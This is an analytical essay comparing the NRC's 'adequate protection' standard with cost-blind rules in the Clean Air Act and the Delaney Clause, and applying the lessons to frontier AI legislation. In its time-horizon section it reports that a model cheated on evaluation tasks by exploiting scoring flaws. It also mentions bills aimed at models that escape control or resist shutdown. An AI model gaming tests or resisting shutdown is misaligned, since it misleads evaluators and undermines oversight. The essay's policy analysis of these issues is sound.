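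Executive Order 14215, of February 2025, had already required independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit their significant rules to the White House budget office before publishing them. That office has reviewed other agencies' rules for decades, largely by comparing costs with benefits. Executive Order 14300 then directed the NRC to consider the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security, as well as safety, when it licenses and regulates. This is close to the balancing that the NRC's predecessor refused to do in the Maine Yankee decision.

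The Atomic Energy Act still applies, and a rule that openly lowered the minimum level of safety to save money would conflict with the 1987 decision. The standing executive order on White House review requires agencies to maximise net benefits only where the law allows it.

Cost could still affect whether the NRC classifies a measure as adequate protection. A White House reviewer who thinks a proposed rule is too expensive can ask whether the measure is necessary for adequate protection. If the NRC then agrees that it is not, the measure has to pass the cost test. There would be some record of this, because agencies are supposed to identify the changes that reviewers ask for. The President's power to remove commissioners may influence a decision without leaving a record, because a commissioner who wants to keep the job can vote that a plant is safe enough.

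Supporters of presidential control reasonably argue that someone the voters chose should be responsible for decisions about acceptable risk. A future President could also dismiss commissioners for being too lenient with owners. Owners could challenge the orders of a commission that a President had pushed to be stricter, but if a President pushed commissioners to keep a doubtful reactor running, they could issue no order, and under *Heckler* a court would probably decline to review that decision.

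## Whether other cost-blind safety laws have the same disputes

The disputes over adequate protection could arise because the phrase is undefined, the NRC imposed a cost test on itself, and its own officials interpret the exceptions to that test. They could also arise under any safety standard that ignores cost. Two other US laws help separate these explanations because Congress wrote them differently from the Atomic Energy Act and from each other. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set its cost-blind standards as numbers. The Delaney Clause, a provision of food law, gave officials no say over how much risk to accept.

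### Why the Supreme Court barred cost from air standards

Since 1970 the Clean Air Act has required EPA to set national limits for common air pollutants at levels "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In 1997 the agency tightened its limits for ozone and for particulate matter, which is fine dust and soot. Trucking companies, other businesses and three states sued, arguing among other things that EPA should have considered the cost of the new limits.

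In *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held that EPA may not consider cost when it sets national air quality standards under the Clean Air Act. Justice Scalia wrote that EPA must find the highest concentration of a pollutant that public health can tolerate, lower it to leave a margin of safety, and set the limit there. Congress had explicitly told EPA to consider cost in other parts of the Act, such as the rules for new cars, so he declined to infer the same permission from a section that did not mention cost. Judge Mikva had drawn a similar inference about the Atomic Energy Act in 1987. Scalia added that Congress would not have granted so large a power through modest words like "adequate margin" and "requisite".

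The businesses objected that a very strict limit might close whole industries, and that the resulting poverty could also make people ill. This resembles Judge Williams's worry about an energy shortage. Scalia agreed that this was "unquestionably true" but answered that Congress had foreseen it. The 1970 law let EPA waive the deadline for a polluting plant, without changing the limit itself, if controls were unavailable and the plant's operation was essential to public health or welfare.

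Justice Breyer reached the same result for a different reason. He would normally read a law's silence as letting regulators weigh serious side effects. But the record showed that Congress had wanted to force industry to develop cleaner technology, and nobody can reliably price technology that does not yet exist. In 1970, opponents warned that cutting car emissions by 90 per cent could destroy the car industry, but the catalytic converter later helped achieve large cuts and the industry survived. This reasoning applies poorly to an existing reactor, whose owner can often get a price for a pump or a flood wall.

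### How the argument moved to the number

*Whitman* settled whether EPA may consider cost, but not how strict a limit should be. Ozone and fine particles do some harm at any concentration above zero, so EPA has to decide how much harm to allow. The appeals court had ruled that EPA's interpretation of the law was unconstitutional because EPA had never explained "how much is too much". The Supreme Court disagreed and read the law's word "requisite" to mean sufficient but not more than necessary, which is hardly more exact than "adequate protection". The practical difference is that EPA has to publish a number that applies to the whole country.

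The latest dispute concerns the annual limit for the finest particles, known as PM2.5. EPA kept it at 12 micrograms per cubic metre in 2020, under President Trump, and cut it to 9 in 2024, under President Biden. Both decisions relied on studies that link illness and death to particle pollution, each of which reports an average concentration. The 2020 Administrator noted that the existing limit was already below the mean of those averages, 13.5. His successor set the limit just below the lowest average in the main US studies, 9.3.

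Cost plays no part in either method, but the two lead to very different costs for industry, so each side had reason to suspect the other's motives. States opposed to the 2024 limit alleged that EPA had been pursuing environmental justice and climate policy. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit dismissed this as conjecture. New studies had appeared since 2020, and EPA's outside scientific advisers, who had split over the old limit, now unanimously called it inadequate. One adviser had sat on both panels and changed sides, which is decent evidence that the science had changed as well as the politics. The court did not claim that 9 was the only defensible limit, and some of the advisers had favoured 10 or 11.

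In November 2025, with President Trump back in office, EPA asked the court to strike down its own 2024 limit, partly because the agency had ignored cost. The industry challengers conceded that EPA must disregard cost when it sets the limit, but argued that it must consider cost when deciding whether to revise it. On 26 June 2026 the judges unanimously rejected this argument because cost would have the same forbidden effect at either stage. In 1987 the same court had rejected a similar NRC plan to weigh cost before tightening its standard. The 2026 panel also held that *Michigan v. EPA*, the decision that led the NRC to consider cost in compliance backfits, does not apply to air standards.

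The limit therefore stands unless EPA replaces it through a new rulemaking. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* treats the case as an example of a court refusing to let the government change a rule without following the proper procedure. But the judges also held that EPA may revise a limit between its five-yearly reviews without first doing a "thorough review" of the science. A lawyer at Bracewell (2026) pointed out that this affects what the present EPA can do, since it had wanted to reconsider the same limit. EPA would still have to base any new limit on health evidence and explain why it had changed its position again.

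### How the argument moved to the deadline

Once EPA has set an air quality standard under the Clean Air Act, states may consider cost in deciding how to meet it. They decide which sources of pollution must cut their emissions and may choose the cheapest combination. Suppose a city has 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter of air and must reach 9 (the figures are invented). If filters on a power station would cost $40 million and replacing old wood stoves would achieve the same reduction for $10 million, the state can choose the stoves. Businesses can ask the state for exemptions, and EPA may extend some deadlines based on how feasible the controls are.

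This gives opponents of a limit a reason to fight over the schedule. In *Whitman*, the Supreme Court upheld the ban on considering cost but threw out EPA's plan for phasing in the ozone limit, because the plan bypassed restrictions Congress added to the Act in 1990. The dispute over fine particles concerns the areas that fail the limit. EPA has two years after setting a limit to designate them, and an area's deadline for cleaner air depends on when it does. According to Mitchell Williams' *Clean Air Act US Court of Appeals Addresses EPA Motion for Vacatur*, EPA urged the court to strike down the 2024 limit before the designations were due on 7 February 2026. In late April, EPA still had not designated any areas. Utility Dive gives 2032 as the year for meeting the new limit, but late designations could push that back.

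Such a delay can save polluters money without anyone claiming that dirtier air is healthy. It is easier to detect than a lenient finding of adequate protection, because the law sets a date and anyone can see when EPA has missed it.

### A ban with no discretion

The Delaney Clause began as a response to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) decision in the 1950s to allow small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. Representative James Delaney wanted the door to such approvals "slammed shut and locked". In 1958 Congress provided that no food additive could be considered safe if it was found to cause cancer in people or animals, and in 1960 it passed an almost identical ban for colourings.

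The clause removed the question that has troubled the NRC since 1988, because officials did not have to decide how much cancer risk was acceptable or whether a ban was worth its cost. Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA, explained the reasoning to Congress in 1960. He said scientists would use their full judgment to decide whether a substance caused cancer, but had no basis for judgment beyond that because nobody knew how to identify a safe dose. If scientists found a way, he would ask Congress for new powers.

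Officials still had to decide whether a substance was a "food additive" and whether a test had shown that it caused cancer. Merrill (1988), a law professor and former FDA chief counsel, explains in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* why those questions became harder. Better chemical analysis had brought more substances within the agency's reach, and more extensive and sensitive animal tests had identified more of them as carcinogens. Some, such as the sweetener saccharin, had been popular for decades. As detection improved, the ban came to cover much smaller risks, though its wording had not changed.

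### Two dyes and four pesticides

The FDA first sought flexibility in the law's definitions. Traces of a chemical can pass from a plastic bottle into a drink, and a 1979 ruling let the agency treat negligible traces as if they were not food additives. A 1984 ruling let it approve a green dye that contained a cancer-causing impurity, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests.

In 1986 the FDA went further and approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, after finding that they caused cancer in animals. Its scientists put the lifetime risk to users at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red. By comparison, a person who spends 17 hours a year in Denver instead of Washington takes on a lifetime risk of about 1 in a million from the stronger cosmic radiation. The FDA argued that any agency may overlook trivial matters.

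Judge Williams wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion striking down both approvals, *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987). He had wanted some room for cost in the NRC case that same year. He accepted that the risks were trivial and that the ban might even make people less safe, since a company barred from using a dye with a 1 in 20 million cancer risk could switch to one with a 1 in 10 million risk of some other poisoning. But in 1960 Congress had heard arguments for allowing tiny doses and had refused. After the lawsuit began, the FDA had also tried redefining "induce cancer" so that a substance could cause tumours in laboratory animals without meeting the legal test. Williams treated this as the same argument in another form. If the rule had become unreasonable, he wrote, the agency should go to Congress.

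EPA had meanwhile tried a similar exception for pesticides. Officials could weigh benefits against risks when they set a limit for residue on a raw crop, and processed food could contain residue up to the same limit. If processing concentrated the residue above that limit, the law treated the residue as a food additive and the Delaney Clause applied. Under a hypothetical limit of 5 parts per million on grapes, raisins with 4 parts would have been legal. But if drying the grapes raised the residue to 15 parts, a cancer-causing pesticide would have been banned from the raisins, however small the risk.

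The Ninth Circuit, in *Les v. Reilly* (1992), refused EPA's exception for four such pesticides. EPA had cited a National Academy of Sciences study that found the rule might ban some pesticides while allowing others with a greater cancer risk. The judges said that only Congress could change the scheme. The ban could also affect raw crops. GAO reported that EPA's policy was to cancel the raw-crop limit for any pesticide that could not get one for processed food. EPA officials thought at least 32 pesticides might be banned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*, and the agency's former head had warned that more harmful ones could replace them.

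Cross describes in *The Consequences of Consensus* how the Food Quality Protection Act of August 1996 took pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause. Officials must now find "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from the residue. Pesticide regulators thus went from a rule that gave them no discretion to a phrase that needs as much interpretation as "adequate protection".

The clause still covers colourings, and its history there also gives some support to people who distrust regulators, because even an automatic ban takes effect only when an official applies it. The 1960 law let companies keep selling existing dyes for two and a half years while they tested them, and the FDA kept extending the period. In 1987 three dyes, including Red No. 3, were still on the temporary list, and the D.C. Circuit declined to order their removal. According to a law review article by Shaheen,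 the FDA barred Red No. 3 from cosmetics in 1990 but continued to allow it in food, and campaigners petitioned for a complete ban in 2022. The agency withdrew its approval for food in January 2025.

### Comparison with the NRC

| | NRC | Clean Air Act | Delaney Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies | The Commission or its staff decide whether each measure is needed for adequate protection | EPA lists a pollutant, and every national limit for it must ignore cost | Agency scientists decide whether a substance is an additive and causes cancer |
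| What triggers a change | New information, or a new judgment about acceptable risk | A review every five years, or sooner if EPA chooses | A cancer finding brings in a new substance, but only Congress can change the rule |
| Where cost comes back | The cost test for further measures, and the choice of method | State plans, exemptions and deadlines | Nowhere in the clause, so the pressure falls on definitions, delay and Congress |

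The dispute over labels is the one most particular to the NRC, because the agency's classification determines whether the same pump faces a cost test. EPA gains nothing by relabelling a national air limit, because it cannot consider cost in setting any version of the limit. Classification did determine whether the Delaney Clause's ban applied, and the FDA tried to stretch the definitions to avoid a ban, much as owners accuse NRC staff of stretching the exceptions to the cost test.

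Critics suspect the NRC of secretly letting cost affect the minimum, and the businesses in *Whitman* accused EPA of the same thing. Scalia replied in a footnote that proof would be a reason to strike down the limit, but not to change the law. Proof is as hard to find at EPA as at the NRC, since an official who wants to spare industry can choose the more forgiving reading of the studies. But a critic of EPA can point to the number, the studies and the advisers' range, and can ask a court to review the choice. When EPA abandoned its 2024 limit, health groups were already in the case and asked the court to decide it. A court would probably refuse to hear a citizen's complaint that NRC officials had let a dangerous plant run. Even at EPA, though, a challenge to the 2020 decision to keep the looser limit has been in court, undecided, for more than five years.

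EPA also avoids the NRC's disputes over why a standard has changed. In 2024 its Administrator justified a change with both new studies and a different weighing of old ones. In the NRC's terms, the new studies might have supported the necessity exception, while the new weighing would have needed the redefinition exception. The Clean Air Act lets EPA revise a limit for both reasons, provided it explains them, so nobody has to argue about which exception applies.

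The EPA has a numerical standard and the FDA had a flat ban, but people with money or health at stake still fought over how officials applied them. This shows that a definition alone would not have ended the NRC's disputes. Two US laws are too few to show that every cost-blind standard leads to similar disputes, and businesses and campaigners can readily sue under both, which makes disputes easier to see.

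Where a law allows officials to consider cost seems to have mattered more than how precise its standard is. The Clean Air Act openly allows for cost in state plans and deadlines, and its ban on considering cost when setting the limits has survived since 1970. The Delaney Clause made no similar allowance, so officials who thought a ban absurd tried to avoid it through their interpretation of "additive" and "induce cancer". Within four years of the courts stopping them, Congress removed pesticides from the clause.

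## Whether a cost-blind minimum for AI would avoid these disputes

Lawmakers who regulate AI did not inherit a phrase like "adequate protection", so they could set a minimum level of safety and state whether it takes cost into account. So far most have avoided setting a minimum. Lawmakers have focused mainly on frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose AI systems.

### What the state laws require

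California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law covering models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws define "catastrophic risk" in almost the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk of a large disaster.

None of these laws requires a developer to keep catastrophic risk below a given level. The California law requires a large developer to write, implement and publish its own "frontier AI framework", according to a digest on CalMatters. The law firm Davis Polk notes that developers in California and New York must explain their approach to setting thresholds for catastrophic risk, so the company chooses the threshold. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the state's bill "very light-touch".

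Illinois adds a yearly independent third-party audit. The law firm Akerman compares this to securities law, because the auditor checks whether a developer follows its stated protocols and the state does not decide which models are good or bad. A developer that wrote a weak framework and followed it should therefore pass.

The structure of the laws suggests that a developer may weigh cost when it decides how much risk to accept, since there is no required level. The little they state about the standard of care supports this reading. The official text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states that collective safety depends partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", and AGORA's *California SB 53*, an archived copy of the California law, has the same clause. "Due care" is a term from negligence law,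 under which courts ordinarily consider how burdensome a precaution would have been.

New York came close to adopting something like adequate protection. The version of the RAISE Act that lawmakers first passed barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A legal commentary on JD Supra noted that the bill defined "critical harm" but left regulators or the courts to define "unreasonable risk". Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill on condition that the legislature amend it, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that much of the text was replaced by California's. The amendments removed the ban, so New York avoided a dispute over the meaning of "unreasonable risk" by giving up the minimum.

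### The European Union's mixture

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets several kinds of minimum. It bans a few practices outright, including some forms of manipulation and social scoring. For "high-risk" uses, such as hiring or medical devices, Article 9 will require the provider to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable", but the high-risk rules do not apply yet. For the largest general-purpose models, Article 55 requires the provider to assess and mitigate "systemic risks" but does not state how far the provider must reduce them.

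Article 9 does not mention the provider's costs. But "acceptable" is as open to interpretation as "adequate", and the provider is the first to judge what is acceptable. The article also calls for an "appropriate balance" in choosing measures, so a company could argue that expense should be considered.

The Act resembles nuclear regulation in two ways. A high-risk system that meets official European technical standards is presumed to comply with the Act, much as a reactor that follows NRC rules is presumed to provide adequate protection. Under Article 82, national authorities can also require further measures for a system that complies but still presents a risk. This power is close to the necessity exception, but the EU has no general cost test that an authority would need to avoid. A provider would therefore have less to gain from disputing how a measure is labeled and more reason to dispute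 whether the system presents a risk.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. The most developed proposal for a minimum is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It would require companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

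The bill defines that phrase, whereas the Atomic Energy Act does not define adequate protection. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is the opposite of the rule in the 1987 nuclear decision, because the bill weighs benefits against risk in setting the minimum itself.

In an invented example, two models each have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, so the expected loss from each is $10 billion. Under a cost-benefit test, a model with expected benefits of $50 billion would pass and one with expected benefits of $5 billion would fail, though they are equally dangerous. In its Maine Yankee decision, the NRC's predecessor refused to reason this way about reactors.

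Read literally, the definition would also let a developer skip a safeguard worth far more than it costs. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would cut the chance of disaster to 1 in 1,000, which reduces the expected loss by $9 billion. It would easily pass the NRC's cost test, but the more valuable model already meets the definition without it. A verifier might read the definition more strictly, and the bill would let the department issue rules that require corrective action in some circumstances. Still, the bill's verification section penalises developers for breaching duties such as hiring the verifier, giving it access and reporting, and lists no penalty for falling short of the benchmark.

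The bill's emergency power looks more like a cost-blind minimum. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model on finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", and the section lists neither cost nor benefit as a factor. A court might read that silence as barring the Secretary from considering cost, as the Supreme Court read the Clean Air Act in *Whitman*. Or it might follow *Michigan v. EPA* and expect the Secretary to give cost some consideration. No court has ruled on the question because the bill is not law.

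The Secretary "may" issue such an order, whereas the NRC must require what it finds necessary for adequate protection. A Secretary who wanted to spare a valuable product could decline to act, or find that the risk was serious but not imminent. Critics of the NRC would recognise this problem, as well as the imbalance in who can object. A developer could demand a hearing within 10 days, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could later go to court. The bill creates no similar route for somebody who thinks the Secretary should have stopped a model. Members of the public could report incidents, but the department would have to review only developers' reports.

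The bill would also let the department raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The department would have to take account of more efficient algorithms, which let a developer build an equally capable model with less computing power. That is a reason to lower the computing threshold, which the department could not do. The EU AI Act, by comparison, lets the European Commission amend its computing threshold as technology changes.

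This text may change. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), on 19 November Trahan released a summary, but not the full text, of a revision that would let more protective state laws remain in force.

### Bills that rely on triggers

Other proposals specify the circumstances in which the government may act. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Under the bill, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term danger that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and the department would have to persuade a federal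 judge. The closed list makes the standard more predictable, but it leaves out any danger its drafters did not foresee.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two stricter approaches. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would define superintelligence by a system's capabilities, including accelerating AI research, getting into secured systems without authorization, and continuing to run when a human tries to shut it down. The bill would bar the release of such systems and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents.

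### Two company policies

AI companies have been using labels of this kind for several years. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ranks dangerous capabilities and requires stronger safeguards at higher ranks. In the April 2025 version, the top rank for hacking ability, "Critical", meant roughly that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

On 7 August 2026, as Reuters reported, OpenAI announced it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach this rank, and paused internal work on it that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model. Two days later it began a limited release. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

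In August, OpenAI resolved doubt in favour of caution, whereas the NRC's presumption of adequacy favours the plant owner. But OpenAI was both owner and regulator, because it classified its own model and had written the rules for what each class required. A critic could fairly ask why a model in the top class was released to anyone, and a security firm could complain that the safeguards block legitimate work. Both complaints have long been made about adequate protection, but here they would be directed at a single company. The dates and announcements are on the record, but the comparison with the NRC is an inference.

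Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Losing ground to a competitor is a cost, so cost now affects whether the company stops. A respectable argument for this is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the pause may leave the most powerful models to less careful developers without reducing anyone's risk. Judge Williams made a similar point in 1987 about closing reactors during a desperate energy shortage. But the commitment would then lapse when rivals are close, which is when the temptation to cut corners is strongest. A government could answer the competitive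 argument by imposing the same rule on every developer in its jurisdiction, which a company cannot do.

### Four ways to write a minimum

A legislature that wanted a cost-blind minimum could choose among at least four designs. The table gives the likely answers to three questions about each design and the basis for those answers.

| Design | Who classifies? | What lets the line move? | Where can cost return? | Basis |
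|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined standard | Officials or licensed verifiers, case by case | A new judgment, with or without new facts | In the judgment, or in a failure to make one | NRC experience, extended to AI by inference |
| Numerical risk limit | Whoever estimates the risk | A new estimate or a new limit | In the choice of limit and assumptions | NRC debates and AI research, with no AI law as a test |
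| Trigger from tests or events | Testers, or whoever confirms the event | A better test or an amended rule | In the scoring and in the required response | Company policies and bills, otherwise inference |
| List of banned acts | Officials and courts | Usually new legislation | In definitions, exceptions and delay | EU text and the Delaney Clause |

The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would improve on the undefined standard in one respect. If models that a verifier had approved fell short, the department would have to revoke the verifier's licence, unless the verifier had identified the failure and the developer had ignored its advice. This penalty, which nobody at the NRC suffered over Davis-Besse, would counteract the verifier's incentive to please the company that hires it. But each verifier would propose its own tests and methods, so two equally risky models could receive different verdicts.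 It would also be hard to show that an approved model had fallen short unless something went badly wrong.

Researchers have focused mostly on numerical limits. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare limits on risk with limits on capability. A risk limit might bar a model from raising the chance of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider risk limits more principled, since risk is what people care about, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk limits to set capability limits, then rely mainly on the capability limits to make decisions. They also think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set the acceptable level of risk.

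This division of labour is sensible, and it resembles the NRC's use of core damage frequency as a stand-in for its health objectives. But it lets people dispute both the risk limit and the capability limit derived from it. A developer who accepts the risk limit could still argue that the capability limit is too strict, and a campaigner could argue that it is too loose. Cost could also influence how the risk limit is converted into a capability limit without anyone mentioning it.

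A trigger is easier to apply because it does not require anyone to estimate the chance of a disaster. Triggers based on events are the easiest, since a regulator can usually establish that a system took part in a major attack, though it may be harder to show that the system caused the damage. But by then the harm has already happened. Triggers based on capability tests can give earlier warning, but they catch well-guarded models along with poorly guarded ones. A legislature could soften this by having the trigger open a mandatory review, as in the presumptive zone that Travers proposed for reactors in 1999, with the decision about release left until afterwards. The review would need its own standard.

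A ban works best for things people do on purpose. The EU can prohibit social scoring because a company or government has to decide to do it. A list of banned acts cannot directly cover a model that escapes control or helps a stranger build a weapon, because the developer does not choose those outcomes. If the list banned releasing any model with certain abilities, it would become a capability trigger. It is also hard to write a ban that requires no judgment. The EU's ban on manipulative techniques applies only if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm", and officials will have to decide how much harm is significant. Congress avoided such words in the Delaney Clause, but the FDA still ended up arguing about the meaning of "induce cancer".

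### A limit at 40 hours

The "time horizon" used by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, illustrates what can happen to a threshold based on a measurement. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Suppose a law required special controls for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, about a working week.

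In June 2026, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate depended on how METR counted runs in which the model had cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the task's scoring. The horizon was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures, about 71 hours if METR left them out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The model would be well under the 40-hour limit on the lowest figure and well over it on the other two. METR did not consider the estimates robust, and it had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

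A smaller invented case shows how this happens. A model attempts 20 tasks that each take a person 40 hours. It completes 8 honestly, fails 6 and cheats on 6. If the tester counts cheating as failure, the model succeeded on 8 of 20 tasks, or 40 per cent, which puts its horizon below 40 hours. If the tester discards the cheating runs, it succeeded on 8 of 14, or 57 per cent, and if the tester counts cheating as success, 14 of 20, or 70 per cent. Both of those rates put the horizon above 40 hours, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three calculations.

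None of these methods is obviously right for a safety rule. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for learning how much useful work a model can do. But it is perverse as a limit on danger, because a model that cheats more often gets a lower score and lighter controls. Counting cheating as success exaggerates ability, since finding the answer key does not show that a model can do a week's engineering. Leaving those runs out discards the ones a safety regulator might most want to examine. A better rule might add a separate trigger for cheating, but that would require a definition of cheating.

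A developer would have good reason to argue for 11.3 hours and a campaigner for one of the higher figures, and both could cite the same tests. The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest. For the hypothetical reactor whose mean and upper estimates fell on either side of the line, the upper estimate was less than four times the mean. A 10-hour limit would have avoided the problem for this model, because all three figures exceed it, but nobody can choose a limit in advance that will fall outside every future model's range.

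Lawmakers could reduce the dispute by writing the scoring method into the rule before the tests take place. That would settle how to treat cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol and similar models, but not how to treat behaviour the drafters had not seen. For that, the agency would need the power to change the method or would have to wait for an amendment. If it had the power, developers would ask whether it was correcting a faulty test or lowering the limit. The NRC's necessity and redefinition exceptions raise the same question. No law yet uses such a limit, so any account of how courts or agencies would answer it for AI is inference.

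### How far the nuclear comparison goes

In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Wasil and colleagues draw on nuclear safety and other high-risk fields to argue that AI developers should have to show that their activities keep risks below limits set by a regulator. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the technique used to estimate core damage frequencies at nuclear reactors.

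Both proposals would put the burden of proof on the developer, as US law does for a company that applies for a reactor licence. They are less useful after approval, when the regulator learns something new, which is when most of the disputes over adequate protection arose. Showing that a risk is below a limit also requires a reasonably good way to measure it.

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by the British policy institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued that AI is too different from nuclear technology to be governed by an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors can count and weigh uranium, while software is easy to copy and hard to define. This objection is strong against a worldwide inspection system but weaker against domestic licensing, which depends less on tracking materials. Even in domestic licensing,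 though, it can be unclear exactly what the regulator has approved, a problem the NRC seldom faces, because a developer can retrain a model or give it new tools in an afternoon. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by requiring new disclosures after a "substantial modification" and by extending emergency orders to models built from the restricted one. The department would have to define "substantial", so this too would need a classification.

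### Why AI rules might do better

The best argument for optimism is that a tester can give a model the same task hundreds of times, whereas nobody can observe a reactor's core damage frequency. Suppose a model's true success rate on tasks of a given length is 60 per cent and the limit is 50 per cent. In 50 independent attempts, it would have about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding on fewer than half and wrongly passing as below the limit. In 200 attempts, the chance would be about 0.2 per cent. An outsider with access to the model could repeat the test, so a regulator's finding would be much easier to check than the staff's estimate for Davis-Besse.

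Repeating a test removes bad luck but not other errors. It would not have settled how METR should treat cheating, and it would not reveal an ability that the testers failed to bring out. These problems limit the argument, but a public dispute over how to score known results is still better than one over a number that nobody can observe.

Lawmakers regulating AI can also write the triggers before they approve products. The NRC had already licensed plants that missed its core damage benchmark, but these lawmakers have no approved products to protect. Developers also replace their models so often that a stricter rule could apply only to the next one. This should give AI companies a weaker version of the plant owners' strongest complaint, that the regulator changed the rules after the plants were built. They could still complain, because a company that has spent billions on computing before a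 test result arrives will also want to recover the money.

Regulators can also restrict a model more selectively than a reactor. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order could apply to particular users, purposes or means of access. A company might lose the revenue from one dangerous feature and keep the rest, whereas the Davis-Besse reactor had to shut down completely for an inspection. The less a safety order costs, the less pressure officials face to avoid finding it necessary. This advantage disappears once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall the copies.

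### Why AI rules might do worse

The NRC has not defined "adequate protection," but extensive regulations support the phrase, and frontier AI has nothing comparable. The FRONTIER Act would give the Department of Commerce 180 days to write minimum requirements for companies' frameworks, and European bodies have been slow to finish the technical standards that would support the EU's presumption of conformity. Under the state laws, a company complies mostly by keeping its own promises. If a regulator presumed that such a company was safe enough, the company would in effect have set the public minimum while considering its own costs.

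A regulator that presumed nothing would have to judge every model afresh, which would multiply the kind of decision that caused trouble at the NRC. It would also have to decide quickly. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, calling three years "a lifetime in AI" when discussing a proposal to bar state rules for that long.

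Accident data are also scarce. Baker Botts observes that the incidents leading laboratories have disclosed include no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion, but that record is weak evidence about the size of the risk. If ten powerful models each had a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster every year, the chance of seeing none in three years would still be about 21 per cent. A regulator who had seen three such years without a disaster could not tell a 5 per cent yearly risk per model from a risk of 1 in 10,000. US reactors have thousands of reactor-years of operation and long records of failed pumps and broken pipes, and their risk estimates are still contested.

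Reporting duties will help. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), developers in Illinois and New York will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The reports could show how often safeguards fail, as the NRC's event reports do for equipment. They will be less useful for estimating the risk of attacks, because criminals and governments adapt to safeguards, so past failures may not predict future ones.

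Economic stakes may also be harder to keep out of a minimum for AI. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. In a statement from his office, Rep. Jay Obernolte wanted regulation to keep pace "without undermining American innovation". Legislators are entitled to care about these stakes, and a law could openly allow for them in its deadlines or choice of safeguards, as the Clean Air Act does for state plans. If a law banned cost from the minimum and gave it no other place, officials facing losses on that scale would probably try to account for them through the definition of the trigger, the scoring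 of the tests or the meaning of "imminent".
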